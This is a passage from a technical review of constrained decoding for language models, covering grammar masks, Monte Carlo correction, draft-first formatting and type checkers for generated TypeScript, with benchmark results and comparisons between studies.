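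The tests covered four tasks. The smaller model was a Llama with 1 billion parameters and the larger a Llama with 8 billion, except in data science, where the two models had 8 billion and 70 billion. The data science task had no grammar mask because the models already wrote grammatical Python. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for molecules, which are scored for drug-likeness on a scale from 0 to 1.

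| Task | Slower check | Smaller model, mask only | Smaller model, full method | Larger model, mask only | Larger model, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a planning goal formally | Simulate the plan and compare the result with the goal | 4.6 | 12.5 | 8.6 | 41.9 |
| Data science in Python | Run the finished lines and look for crashes | 11.4 (no mask) | 28.5 | 21.3 (no mask) | 40.7 |
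| SQL queries | Check that each column belongs to a table in the query | 25.0 | 34.8 | 55.9 | 62.0 |
| Drug-like molecules | Validate the unfinished molecule | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

In every task except SQL, the smaller model with the full method beat a model about eight times its size that used at most a mask. In data science, the 70-billion-parameter model with the method also beat Codex, an older 175-billion-parameter OpenAI model trained for code. When the larger model used the method too, it beat the smaller one in all four tasks.

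Correcting masking's bias accounts for only a modest part of these gains. With the larger model, the weights alone raised the SQL score from 55.9% to 59.7% and the molecule score from 0.19 to 0.23, and made no significant difference to planning goals. Loula and colleagues suggest that the bias may be milder in formal languages than in ordinary prose. Outside SQL, the slower checks and the redrawing of texts mattered more. The data-science check ran unfinished programs on the benchmark's own test case, an advantage many users lack, although it looked only for crashes and not for wrong results.

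Training can replace some of this extra generation. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt a model to a grammar without examples of correct outputs. The reward is high when an unchanged copy of the model assigns high probability to the output given the input and to the input given the output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, the trained models scored 9.8 points higher on average than the originals with greedy masked decoding, with the same amount of computation per text. On two of the tasks, they matched or beat sequential Monte Carlo, which used ten times as much generation. However, the method changes the model's weights and optimises this reward rather than reproducing the original model's proportions.

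### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with one finished text and revises it. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Write a valid text under the mask.
2. Choose a position in the text, keep everything before it, and write a new ending under the mask.
3. Accept the new text with probability min(1, [p(new) × r(old)] / [p(old) × r(new)]), where r(new) is the probability of proposing the new text from the old one and r(old) that of the reverse. Otherwise keep the old text.
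4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times and return the current text.

The acceptance rule needs only the ratio of two probabilities, so Z, which nobody can compute for a real grammar, cancels out.

In the two-token example, suppose the algorithm always rewrites the whole text. If the current text starts with a, masking proposes the b text one time in ten, and the rule always accepts it. If the current text starts with b, masking proposes the a text nine times in ten, but the rule accepts it only one time in nine. The chance of switching is therefore 10% per round in either direction, so the split between the two texts becomes even over time. The share of texts starting with a falls from 90% to 54% after ten rounds.

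Each round requires up to one more generation, and the rounds must run one after another. The output is valid whenever the user stops. Its distribution gets steadily closer to the right one but is exact only in the limit. On 15 benchmark problems that ask for logical expressions over binary numbers, ten rounds of complete rewriting with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reduced the estimated divergence about fivefold compared with masking.

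Getting the proportions right matters most to a user who needs many different outputs. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues used generated texts as starting inputs for a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by feeding software many altered inputs. The fuzzer reached 28.3% of the branches in SQLite's code with inputs from plain masking and 33.7% with inputs from their method. However, of their method's three variants, the one with the best coverage was slightly further from the model's distribution than the other two, so a closer match does not always give more useful inputs. They tested one model and two programs.

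### Drafting before constraining

All these methods aim to reproduce the model's own preferences among valid texts, which helps only if those preferences are good. In an example from Reddy and colleagues, the prompt asks for x if 3(2x − 1) = 81, and the output must be a JSON object containing only the answer. Under masking, the model wrote 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

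The feasible mass was close to zero at the start of this text because the model would normally begin with a word such as "Ok" rather than a brace. But every valid text has the same opening, so the low values of α(t) there don't change the texts' relative probabilities. Rejection sampling would probably give much the same answers. The format is more likely to cause problems by forcing the model to answer before it has worked through the problem.

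Draft-conditioned constrained decoding, which Reddy and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lets the model do the working first:

1. A model writes a free draft with no format rules.
2. The same model, or another one, receives the prompt and the draft and writes the final output under the mask.

The output is guaranteed to have valid syntax, as with ordinary masking. The method does not sample from p(z)/Z, even approximately, because the draft changes the model's probabilities. After a draft that contains the answer, a brace becomes a likely next token. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, drafting raised the 1-billion-parameter model's average feasible mass from 0.46 to 0.82.

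Reddy and colleagues tested six Llama and Qwen models on mathematics and logic. An answer counted only if it was correct and in the required format. The table gives the percentage of answers that counted on MATH500 and on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

| Model | GSM8K, mask only | GSM8K, draft first | MATH500, mask only | MATH500, draft first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.2 | 39.0 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
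| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 49.4 | 73.9 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 73.2 | 84.5 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 81.6 | 91.3 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80.9 | 83.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 86.4 | 95.2 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

The gains were largest for the two smallest models. Gains were smaller on FOLIO, a logic benchmark, where the 1-billion-parameter model improved from 19.7% to 21.7%. The size of some gains is uncertain because the paper also gives 12.6% and 13.8% for the smallest model's MATH500 score with drafting. None of the benchmarks involved writing ordinary program code.

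Writing twice increased the running time on MATH500 by between 13% and 46% for the four smallest models. Part of the improvement comes from generating more text. When Reddy and colleagues gave both methods the same total number of tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model still improved from 6.4% to 15.8%, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved only from 14.0% to 17.4%. The 8-billion-parameter model gained less than one point from a draft of 256 tokens.

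The final output is rarely better than the draft. For the four smallest models, the second step corrected a wrong draft in at most 3.3% of cases and spoiled between 16% and 27% of the right drafts. A high feasible mass is also an imperfect sign of a good draft. With five drafts per problem, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 47% when the draft with the highest feasible mass was selected and 50% with a majority vote.

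Reddy and colleagues also compare pairs of small models with larger constrained ones, mostly by dividing accuracy by the number of parameters. Converted back into plain accuracy, their GSM8K scores are about 91% for a 7-billion-parameter drafter with a 1.5-billion-parameter formatter and 86% for the constrained 14-billion-parameter model. On MATH500, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen scored 38% as both drafter and formatter, against 29% for the constrained 8-billion-parameter Llama. The MATH500 comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the small Qwen already did better than the Llama without any constraint (46% against 39%).

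Comparisons within the Qwen family are fairer. On both benchmarks, each Qwen model with drafting matched or beat the next larger one with masking alone. The larger model would improve with drafting as well, so these results mainly show how much masking can hurt performance and are weaker evidence that small models are sufficient.

### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

Tam and colleagues made this a prominent question in 2024 with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, a study of how format restrictions affect language models. Reddy and colleagues cite it and two later works, and put the loss under strict formats at 10 to 30% compared with free text. But Loula and colleagues found that a grammar mask improved the 8-billion-parameter model in all three tasks where they used one. Its SQL score, for example, rose from 53.1% to 55.9%. They note that several earlier papers had found the same.

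These results are compatible because the tasks differ. In the SQL task, the formal text is itself the answer, so an output with a syntax error scores nothing, and masking can prevent that failure. In a mathematics problem, JSON is only the format for presenting the answer, and researchers can accept a correct answer in free text.

The loss could come from asking for the format or from enforcing it. Reddy and colleagues separated the two effects on MATH500 by counting correct answers in any format. Describing the JSON format in the prompt lowered the six models' scores by between 0.2 and 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28 points. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.4% with a plain prompt, 71.2% with the format in the prompt and 43.6% with the mask. The format included a list of steps before the answer, so a lack of room for working cannot explain the whole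 loss. Notation may have contributed, because JSON requires a double backslash where mathematical markup has a single one, so a model can damage a correct formula while copying it.

However, software that needs valid JSON cannot use many of the answers counted in the 71.2%. When Reddy and colleagues also required valid JSON, the same model scored 40.4% with prompting alone, slightly less than with masking. On GSM8K, every model up to 8 billion parameters did better with masking than with a prompt that described the format. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 49.4% with masking and 13.3% with the prompt. Only the 14-billion-parameter model did better with the prompt, at 91.1% against 86.4%. So small models seem to need masking most, even though it can make them lose many correct answers.

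Masking can still lower accuracy when it starts only after a reasoning model has written out its working. Reddy and colleagues tested this on MATH500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek R1. It scored 63.2% with unmasked answers and 51.2% when the mask applied only to the final answer. When the model's working was passed to an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, which then wrote the JSON, the score rose to 62.6%. The improvement may be due partly to the separate drafting step and partly to the Qwen model being better at writing JSON.

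## Type-directed generation: checking whether partial code can still be well typed

Grammar constraints do not prevent most compilation errors. Mündler and colleagues found that 94% of compilation errors in TypeScript were failed type checks. Preventing these errors during generation requires a prefix checker for types.

### Why a grammar cannot express typing rules

A type checker works upwards from the smallest parts of an expression. *AGDecode* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) gives the example `(5 + 2.3) + "oops"` in a small language that can add numbers but not text. The checker labels 5 as a whole number and 2.3 as a decimal, so their sum is a decimal. It then rejects the outer sum because no rule allows adding text to a decimal.

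A grammar could enforce this much by using separate symbols for numeric expressions and text expressions. Variables are harder because a variable's type depends on its declaration, which may be many lines earlier. A type checker therefore keeps a symbol table, a list of the declared names and their types. A context-free grammar can't represent such a table, because each of its rules applies regardless of what surrounds the symbol. The parser's stack can't replace the table either, because the parser works only at the top of the stack and removes entries as it goes, while a program may use its variables in any order and any number of times.

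For a fixed list of variables, a grammar could allow exactly those names in the right places, but each new declaration would require a new grammar.

### What a partial expression could still become

A prefix checker needs more than a symbol table. The earlier example `parseInt(num`, where a number stands in place of text, comes from this unfinished TypeScript function:

```typescript
function is_int(text: string): boolean {
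    const num = Number(text);
    return !isNaN(num) && parseInt(num
```

Finding out whether any continuation would turn the argument into text is a version of a problem that logicians call type inhabitation, which asks whether any expression of a given type exists. Mündler and colleagues compare five continuations:

| Continuation | Grammar check | Type check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | Rejects | Rejects | The bracket after `parseInt` is still open |
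| `ber` | Accepts | Rejects | No variable has the name `number` |
| `()` | Accepts | Rejects | `num` is a number, so the program cannot call it |
| `, 10)` | Accepts | Rejects | The comma ends the first argument while it is still a number |
| `.toString()` | Accepts | Accepts | This converts the number to text |

Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. With the type check, it wrote `.toString()` and completed the function correctly.

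### Prefix automata and the search over types

Mündler and colleagues build their checker as a prefix automaton. Every state it can reach has some continuation that leads to a complete valid program, which is not guaranteed in an ordinary automaton. The decoder can therefore test a token by passing its characters to the automaton one at a time and rejecting the token if no state is left afterwards.

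Unlike a finite automaton, this one creates new states as the program grows. Each state records which construct the model is writing, the current symbol table and, where the context demands one, the type that the expression must have in the end. The automaton combines many small parts:

- Where the program uses a variable, the automaton accepts only names in the symbol table.
- Where it declares a variable, the automaton accepts any name that is not in the table yet. This never leads to a dead end, since the model can always add another character to make the name new.
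- At the end of a block, the automaton drops the names declared inside it.
- At the end of a function, it accepts the closing brace only if every path through the function returns a value of the right type.

When an expression must have a certain type, the checker first lists the types that the expression could have without any further operation. For example, if a number variable `x` and a string variable `xy` are in scope, the unfinished name `x` could still be either, so the list includes both types. The checker then searches for a chain of operations that leads from one of these types to the required one.

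The checker searches a graph in which each point is a type and each arrow is an operation. From "number", the arrow `.toString` leads to "function that returns text", and calling that function leads to "text". Because this path exists, the checker allows a `.` after `num`. It rejects a `(` because no arrow for a function call starts at "number".

This graph can be infinite. In TypeScript, every value has a member `valueOf`, a function that returns the value itself. The `valueOf` of a function is therefore a function that returns a function, and so on without end. To keep the search finite, the checker skips types with more layers of functions than both the starting type and the goal, unless they lead to a basic type that the search has not reached yet. This makes the checker incomplete, since it may reject a valid continuation that passes through a skipped type. It remains sound because every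 path it finds corresponds to code that the model could write.

Mündler and colleagues proved soundness for a small core language. Their TypeScript version relies on about 400 unit tests and frequent comparisons with the official compiler. It has about 11,000 lines of code, compared with 427,000 in that compiler, and covers only part of the language. Partly because writing such a checker takes so much work, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues later ran the existing Rust compiler during generation instead.

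The TypeScript version is also deliberately stricter than TypeScript. It requires a type for every function parameter and return value, and a type or an initial value for every variable. The official compiler can often infer missing types, but sometimes they are not what the programmer intended. In one case, Gemma 2 9B created an empty list and tried to add numbers to it. The program failed because the compiler had given the list a type that allowed no elements. The constraint made the model write out the type, which solved the problem.

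### Results on TypeScript

When Mündler and colleagues ran this checker on every token in the vocabulary, every task hit the five-minute limit. So they used lazy checking, in which the decoder picks a token first and tests only that one. Even with the smallest model, the checker accepted the first choice 99.4% of the time.

The experiments covered six models: Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 32B, DeepSeek Coder 33B and CodeLlama 34B. Only the two smallest are small by this report's definition. The tasks came from TypeScript versions of two standard sets of short programming problems, HumanEval (159 problems, four attempts each) and MBPP (384 problems, one attempt each). The models had to write a function from a description (synthesis), translate one from Python, or repair one that did not compile, using the compiler's error message.

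In code synthesis, the paper reports that compilation errors fell by an average of 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP, but the reductions calculated from the counts in its table average 75.3% and 52.1%. A perfect grammar constraint would have removed only 9.0% of the errors on HumanEval and 4.8% on MBPP.

The effect on functional correctness was much smaller. In relative terms, pass@1 rose by 3.5% in synthesis (about 2 percentage points), 5.0% in translation, and 37.0% in repair, where the starting point was low. Gemma 2 2B, for example, correctly repaired 11.6% of the broken HumanEval programs without the constraint and 20.9% with it.

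The gain in synthesis is limited because most programs compiled without the constraint, and many of those that compiled only with it still did the wrong thing. The figures below combine both sets of problems, with 1,020 programs per model. The last column is calculated from the changes in pass@1.

| Model | Programs that did not compile | Still not compiling with type constraints | Rescued programs that passed the tests |
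|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 170 | 71 | 15 of 99 (15%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75 | 23 | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35 | 9 | 17 of 26 (65%) |

The smallest model had the most compilation errors to fix but gained the least from each fix. A type error in its code was often only one of several mistakes. No constrained Gemma model matched the next larger unconstrained one on any of the three tasks.

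Because their checker does not cover all of TypeScript, Mündler and colleagues kept every program that compiled without constraints and made a constrained attempt only when the first one failed. The results therefore don't measure whether the constraint harms programs that would have compiled without it. They also include no second unconstrained attempt, which might have fixed some programs by chance.

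The paper reports that the median time per synthesis task rose by an average of 39.1% on HumanEval and 52.1% on MBPP. Much of this increase is probably avoidable, since the checker is written in Python and its developers have not optimised it for speed.

The remaining compilation errors came mostly from programs the model never finished writing. In one HumanEval task, CodeLlama 34B tried to call `.sort` on a number, which has no such method. The constraint steered it to `.toString` instead, and it then kept adding string operations until it reached the output limit. Each addition was well typed, but the program no longer solved the task after the first correction.

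### Asking static analysis for valid names

An older method gets its information from tools that programmers already use. When a programmer types a full stop after an object's name, the editor lists the members that the object has. It finds them through static analysis, which examines code without running it. Agrawal, Kanade and colleagues (2023), in *Monitor-Guided Decoding of Code LMs with Static Analysis of Repository Context*, passed these lists to the decoder:

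1. The model writes freely until it produces a full stop after an object.
2. A program called the monitor asks the static analysis which names may follow.
3. The decoder masks every token that does not fit the start of one of those names.
4. After each token, the monitor drops the names that no longer match. Once a name is complete, the model writes freely again.

This gives the model information it may not have. In one Java example, the object's type was defined in another file, and two models guessed that it had members called `host` and `port`, neither of which existed. The static analysis covers the whole project, so it could supply the real names.

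Agrawal and colleagues tested the technique on 1,420 methods from 100 Java projects, all published after the models' training data ended. They compared SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 (175 billion). The table gives percentages for the best of six attempts at each task.

| Measure | SantaCoder | SantaCoder with monitor | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 with monitor |
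|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code compiles | 60.0 | 73.0 | 62.7 | 74.3 |
| Next name matches the original | 82.4 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Share of the original method matched before the first difference | 32.1 | 34.3 | 38.8 | 39.9 |

With the monitor, the small model beat the unaided large one on the first two measures, which are closest to what the monitor enforces. On the third, which depends on the rest of the method, it stayed behind when each model had one attempt, and it needed four attempts to beat the large model's one. When the large model also had the monitor, it led on every measure. Agrawal and colleagues did not run the programs on tests, so the comparison doesn't show which model's code worked more often.

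Adding the relevant type definitions to the prompt also raised SantaCoder's compilation rate, from 60.0% to 64.6%, but this was a smaller gain than the monitor's. Combining the two raised the rate to 75.0%. Evidently, the model did not always use the right names even when they were in the prompt.

The monitor covers much less than the prefix automaton. It checks that a member exists, but not whether the finished expression has the type its context requires. It also depends on editor tools that use heuristics for incomplete code, so it may suggest incorrect names or omit correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues showed on ten small examples that the same design can enforce other rules, such as the right number of arguments or a ban on reading a file after closing it.

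Static analysis is less reliable in Python, where type declarations are optional. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) examined Python code from six models, three of them with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Between 8% and 40% of the responses used library features that do not exist, and static tools detected 14% to 85% of these, depending on the model and benchmark. False alarms were also common. On one benchmark, only 34% of the Qwen3 8B programs that the type checker Pyright flagged contained an error. A decoder that treated such warnings as strict constraints would block a lot of working code.

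### Pruning sets of syntax trees

Both the monitor and the prefix automaton work on the text of the program, so their developers must handle spelling, brackets and operator order as well as types. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates these concerns. The user supplies a grammar and "pruners", functions that remove unwanted programs from a set. The pruners work on syntax trees, which represent a program's structure without its punctuation.

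Suppose the task is to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and the model has written `1+2`. ChopChop checks this prefix as follows:

1. It lists the ways in which the last symbol could continue. The 2 may be a complete number or the beginning of a longer one, such as 221.
2. It builds the set of all syntax trees that the prefix could lead to. The set is infinite, but it repeats itself, so the system can store it as a finite structure with loops.
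3. One pruner removes all trees that contain an even number, and another removes all trees with an odd total.
4. If any tree is left, the prefix is viable.

Here `1+221` is still possible, so the prefix passes. If the model now proposes another plus sign, the 2 can no longer be extended. Every possible tree then contains an even number, so ChopChop rejects the token.

Nagy and colleagues wrote a type pruner for a subset of TypeScript in the same way. The difficult case is a function call in which neither the function nor its argument is complete, because infinitely many pairs of types could fit together. The pruner checks the argument only once the function is known. It keeps every well-typed program but lets some dead ends through, so it is complete but unsound. Mündler and colleagues chose soundness over completeness. According to Nagy and colleagues, no checker for this problem can have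 both. ChopChop checks the whole program again before returning it, so a dead end wastes time but does not produce an ill-typed result.

They tested three models at five temperatures on the 72 MBPP problems that their subset of TypeScript can express, which gave 360 programs per model. The table shows how many compiled.

| Method | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B | CodeLlama 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
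| No constraint | 214 | 308 | 259 |
| Grammar only | 126 | 289 | 236 |
| ChopChop | 274 | 339 | 319 |
| Tool by Mündler and colleagues | 337 | 351 | 347 |

The grammar alone did harm because it covered only a subset of TypeScript, so it blocked ordinary code that would have compiled. The same restriction explains most of the gap between ChopChop and the older tool, which supports more of the language. Language coverage seems to have mattered more here than soundness or completeness. The test measured only whether the programs compiled, not whether they worked. ChopChop was also slow, adding 107 to 173 milliseconds per token for CodeLlama 13B, which takes 81 milliseconds per token without constraints.

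ChopChop's main advantage is that it can enforce properties other than types. In a second test, the models had to restructure short programs without changing what they compute. ChopChop applied rules such as "x + y equals y + x" to the original program and allowed only results that those rules could produce. When the prompt asked for clearly marked code, CodeLlama 7B produced an equivalent program in 13 of 50 runs without constraints, 23 with a grammar and 41 with ChopChop. In one grammar-only run, the output was an English sentence that happened to parse as a series of function calls. However, a model could satisfy ChopChop's constraint by copying the original program, so these figures don't measure how well the models restructured the programs.

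Some conflicts appear too late for any of these methods to fix. In one program, CodeLlama 7B declared a variable as constant and later tried to change it inside a loop. A type constraint blocks the change, but the decoder cannot take back the declaration, which was the real mistake. Nagy and colleagues observed that models rarely recover from this and often fill the remaining space with comments or useless code. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) objects more broadly that constrained decoding excludes ill-typed programs without teaching the model the type system, so it may even worsen the model's choices among well-typed programs. The paper instead trains models on code interleaved with reasoning about the type of each piece.

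### Designing a language that is easier to check

*Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) changes the programming language to suit the checker. The goal is for a model to write code for new video game character abilities during play. No programmer can review this code before it runs, and an error could crash the game.

As the program grows, their system writes new grammars by filling in templates for small parts of the language, such as text expressions, with names from the symbol table. After the program declares a text variable `title`, for instance, the grammar for text expressions includes `title`. If the code so far allows several readings, the system keeps a parser for each and drops those the next piece of code rules out.

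The number of readings could grow quickly, so the team designed sLua, a simplified version of the scripting language Lua. In sLua, a variable's type comes before its value, so the kind of expression needed is known before the parser reaches it. It also has no recursive functions, no missing values and no lists that can grow, and the game limits how often a loop can repeat. These restrictions let the team prove that every script the model finishes will run to the end without an error.

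The test used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, which is not a small model. The constrained model failed only when it did not finish a script within 1,500 tokens, and it succeeded more often than unconstrained Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Claude produced slightly more scripts of the highest quality. When both could retry after an error, 38 of Claude's 80 results scored at least 90 out of 100, compared with 33 for the constrained model. Claude also scored the results and may have favoured its own. The constraint slowed Qwen from 18.9 to 7.6 tokens per second.

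### Types from a database query

Sometimes the surrounding code already determines the type, so no search is necessary. *Play by the Type Rules* (Glenn, Samuel and Liu, 2025) studies database queries that contain questions for a language model. One query checks whether LeBron James is older than Steph Curry. The database holds only Curry's age, so the model has to supply James's. A reply such as "The answer is 40" would spoil the comparison, which needs a number rather than a sentence.

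The system infers the answer's type from the position of the question in the query. If the query compares the answer with a whole number, the model may write only digits. If the query looks for the answer in a column of city names, the model must choose a name from that column, which prevents mismatches such as "Washington D.C." and "Washington DC". These constraints are simple enough for a finite automaton to enforce. However, they can force a wrong answer, because the model has to pick a listed city even if the right one is missing.

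Glenn and colleagues tested Llama models on 1,000 questions that require both tables and Wikipedia text. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote the queries, and smaller models answered the questions inside them. Type constraints raised the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 6.6 points to 45.3%, about the same as an 8-billion-parameter model that answered directly from retrieved text (45.6%). With the same queries, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 50.1% and the 1-billion-parameter model only 12.7%. The result supports using a small model for narrow steps within a plan written by a much larger model.

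### Properties beyond types

A well-typed program can still crash. Maghera and colleagues give this unfinished C function as an example:

```c
void foo(int num) {
    int *x = malloc(sizeof(int));
    *x = 16 / num;
```

All the types are correct, but the last line has two faults. `malloc` returns a null pointer if it can't allocate memory, and writing to that address is an error. The division fails if `num` is zero. Later code can't repair either fault, so a decoder that enforces these rules has to block the line until the program has checked both values.

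Maghera and colleagues argue that ChopChop is poorly suited to such rules because the rules depend on the values of variables. Its sets of trees would need a separate symbol for each possible value, and a single C integer can usually take more than four billion values. AGDecode instead leaves gaps for the unwritten code and translates the rules into logical formulas. It passes these to a solver, a program that determines whether the formulas can all be true at once.

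Maghera and colleagues proved that the method is sound and complete if the solver always finds the answer, but real solvers sometimes return "unknown". The decoder can then reject the token, which preserves the guarantee but may block valid code, or it can let the model continue and rely on a later check, which may mean discarding what the model has written since.

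## When the checker rejects valid programs

Mündler and colleagues used their TypeScript checker only on programs that had already failed to compile. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) ran the same checker on every program from the first token, and the models solved fewer tasks than they did without it.

### Constraining every program

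The experiment used the same six models, with 2 to 34 billion parameters, and the same two sets of problems. Each model attempted the 159 HumanEval problems with and without the checker, ten times at each of three temperatures (0.1, 0.5 and 1.0). Only Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B, the weakest and strongest models on HumanEval, also attempted the 390 MBPP problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests, and as a failure if the model had not finished after 1,000 tokens or 300 seconds.

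Unconstrained code was correct more often in all 24 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in all but two: Gemma 2 2B and CodeLlama 34B on HumanEval at a temperature of 1.0. The table gives percentages for HumanEval at a temperature of 0.1.

| Model | Correct, no constraint | Correct, constrained | Compiled, no constraint | Compiled, constrained | Unfinished, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
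| Gemma 2 2B | 35.7 | 32.0 | 91.8 | 90.7 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.4 | 50.5 | 92.6 | 92.7 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 67.6 | 98.3 | 94.6 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.3 | 72.3 | 98.1 | 90.9 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 74.8 | 68.0 | 98.3 | 95.6 | 6.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 50.3 | 46.5 | 92.6 | 94.9 | 4.4 |

On MBPP at the same temperature, the checker lowered Gemma 2 2B's score from 50.4% to 44.9% and Qwen's from 79.5% to 70.1%.

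The loss does not vary consistently with model size. At higher temperatures, the checker helped weaker models produce code that compiles. At temperature 1.0, for example, it raised Gemma 2 2B's compilation rate on HumanEval from 83.3% to 87.6%, but the share of correct programs still fell slightly.

Some of the damage comes from this particular implementation. Among Qwen's constrained programs, 9.1% did not compile, but only 3.5% ran out of tokens or time. Checker crashes explain part of the remainder. The checker is also slow, so some programs that reached the time limit may just have needed more time.

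### Calls to functions that come later in the file

The main problem is that the checker is incomplete. It does not support enums, user-defined classes, most imports, or calls to functions defined later in the program. The models often use these features because they are ordinary TypeScript.

One HumanEval problem asks how many even and odd palindromes there are between 1 and n. Without the checker, Gemma 2 2B solved it with a helper function (shortened here):

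```typescript
function even_odd_palindrome(n: number): [number, number] {
    let evenCount = 0, oddCount = 0;
    for (let i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
        if (isPalindrome(i) && i % 2 === 0) evenCount++;
        else if (isPalindrome(i)) oddCount++;
    }
    return [evenCount, oddCount];
}
function isPalindrome(num: number): boolean {
    const str = num.toString();
    return str === str.split('').reverse().join('');
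}
```

The official compiler accepts this program, but the checker rejects it because its symbol table has no `isPalindrome` when the model reaches the first call. The checker accepts the letters `is`, since built-in functions such as `isNaN` begin that way, and then blocks the `P`. The decoder cannot delete `is`, so the model completed the name as `isNaN`, which tests whether a value is "not a number" and returns false for every whole number. The model then wrote the palindrome test in a helper called `isN`, which nothing in the program calls. The resulting program compiles but gives wrong answers. In other cases, the same forced choice made the model repeat itself until it reached a limit.

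If the checker allowed calls to functions defined later in the program, it could no longer reject an invented name as soon as the model writes it. It would have to accept the name and then require the model to define it before the program ends.

To measure how often the checker rejects valid code, Biagiola and colleagues collected every program that Gemma 2 2B had written without constraints for HumanEval and that the official compiler accepted. The checker rejected 982 of these 4,231 programs, or 23%.

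They also calculated how probable each program was under the unconstrained model. At a temperature of 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less probable than the unconstrained ones on 22% of tasks and significantly more probable on only 2%. On tasks that Gemma 2 2B solved both with and without the checker, the two sets of programs were about equally probable. This suggests that the checker does little harm when it accepts the model's usual solution, and that most of the harm occurs when the checker allows only continuations that the model considers improbable.

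Other incomplete checkers produce similar failures. Nagy and colleagues used a grammar that did not allow `new Array(...)`. Models instead wrote `newArray(...)`, a call to a function that does not exist, even though the prompt had told them to avoid unsupported constructs.

The game language of Li and colleagues has no comments, and they stated this in the prompt. Qwen2.5-32B-Coder still tried to start a comment with a slash. The parser accepted the first slash as a division sign but blocked the second, and the model then wrote line after line of meaningless arithmetic until it ran out of tokens. Li and colleagues suggest forbidding line breaks inside expressions, which would have stopped the model from starting a comment there.

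### How much a mask can cost

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proved in *Constrained Decoding* that masking cannot make a correct answer less likely if the constraint allows that answer. At each step, masking divides the probability of an allowed token by the total probability of all allowed tokens. That total never exceeds 1, so the probability of a valid text cannot fall.

Their proof covers tasks with one correct answer, but it extends to tasks with many correct programs by adding up the programs' probabilities. Let A be the total probability of the correct programs that the checker accepts, and R the total for those it rejects. The model succeeds with probability A + R without the checker and at least A with it, so the loss is at most R. A complete checker has an R of zero, so the checker cannot lower the share of correct programs unless it crashes or takes too long. The distortion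 described earlier can make masking worse than an ideal correction, but not worse than no constraint.

The TypeScript results fit this bound. Before any extra training, about 72% of the unconstrained HumanEval programs passed the checker. If the checker rejected Qwen's correct programs at the same rate as the rest, R would be about 23 percentage points. The actual loss was 10 points, which suggests the model often found another correct program that the checker accepted.

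The bound also helps to explain the large losses that Reddy and colleagues measured on mathematics problems. They counted correct answers in any format, including free text, which a JSON mask rejects. Nguyen and colleagues, who counted only answers in the required format, found that masking generally maintained or improved accuracy on reasoning tasks when the prompt and required format stayed the same. Those tasks did not include code.

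### Why the earlier study found a gain

Mündler and colleagues constrained only the attempts that followed a failure to compile. A program that does not compile also fails its tests, so the constraint could not turn a success into a failure. Biagiola and colleagues measured the effect of the existing checker when it is always on.

Both studies tested models on HumanEval at a temperature of 1.0, so their results are comparable. The figures are percentages of correct programs.

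| Model | Mündler and colleagues, no constraint | Constraint after a failure | Biagiola and colleagues, no constraint | Constraint always on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1 | 30.2 | 28.5 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.6 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 70.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 74.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 61.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0 | 43.4 | 40.8 | 39.4 |

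The unconstrained scores differ by less than 3 points for every model, so the opposite conclusions probably come from how each team used the checker. This is an inference from the two designs, since neither team ran both procedures.

Part of the gain in the earlier study may also come from the second attempt itself, since Mündler and colleagues did not test a plain retry.

Their repair experiment gives a rough idea of how often a plain retry would have succeeded. Each model received the 292 HumanEval programs, from all six models, that had failed to compile, along with the error messages. Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B repaired 17.5% of them and Gemma 2 9B repaired 24.0%. In the synthesis task, constrained second attempts fixed 15 of CodeLlama's own 86 failures (17%) and 11 of Gemma 2 9B's 45 (24%), as calculated from the changes in pass@1. Gemma 2 27B did much better with constraints,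 fixing 11 of 15 failures (73%), compared with 38.4% in plain repair. The two sets of programs differ, and only the repair attempts had error messages to work from. Still, the figures suggest that ordinary retries could have produced much of the gain for some models.

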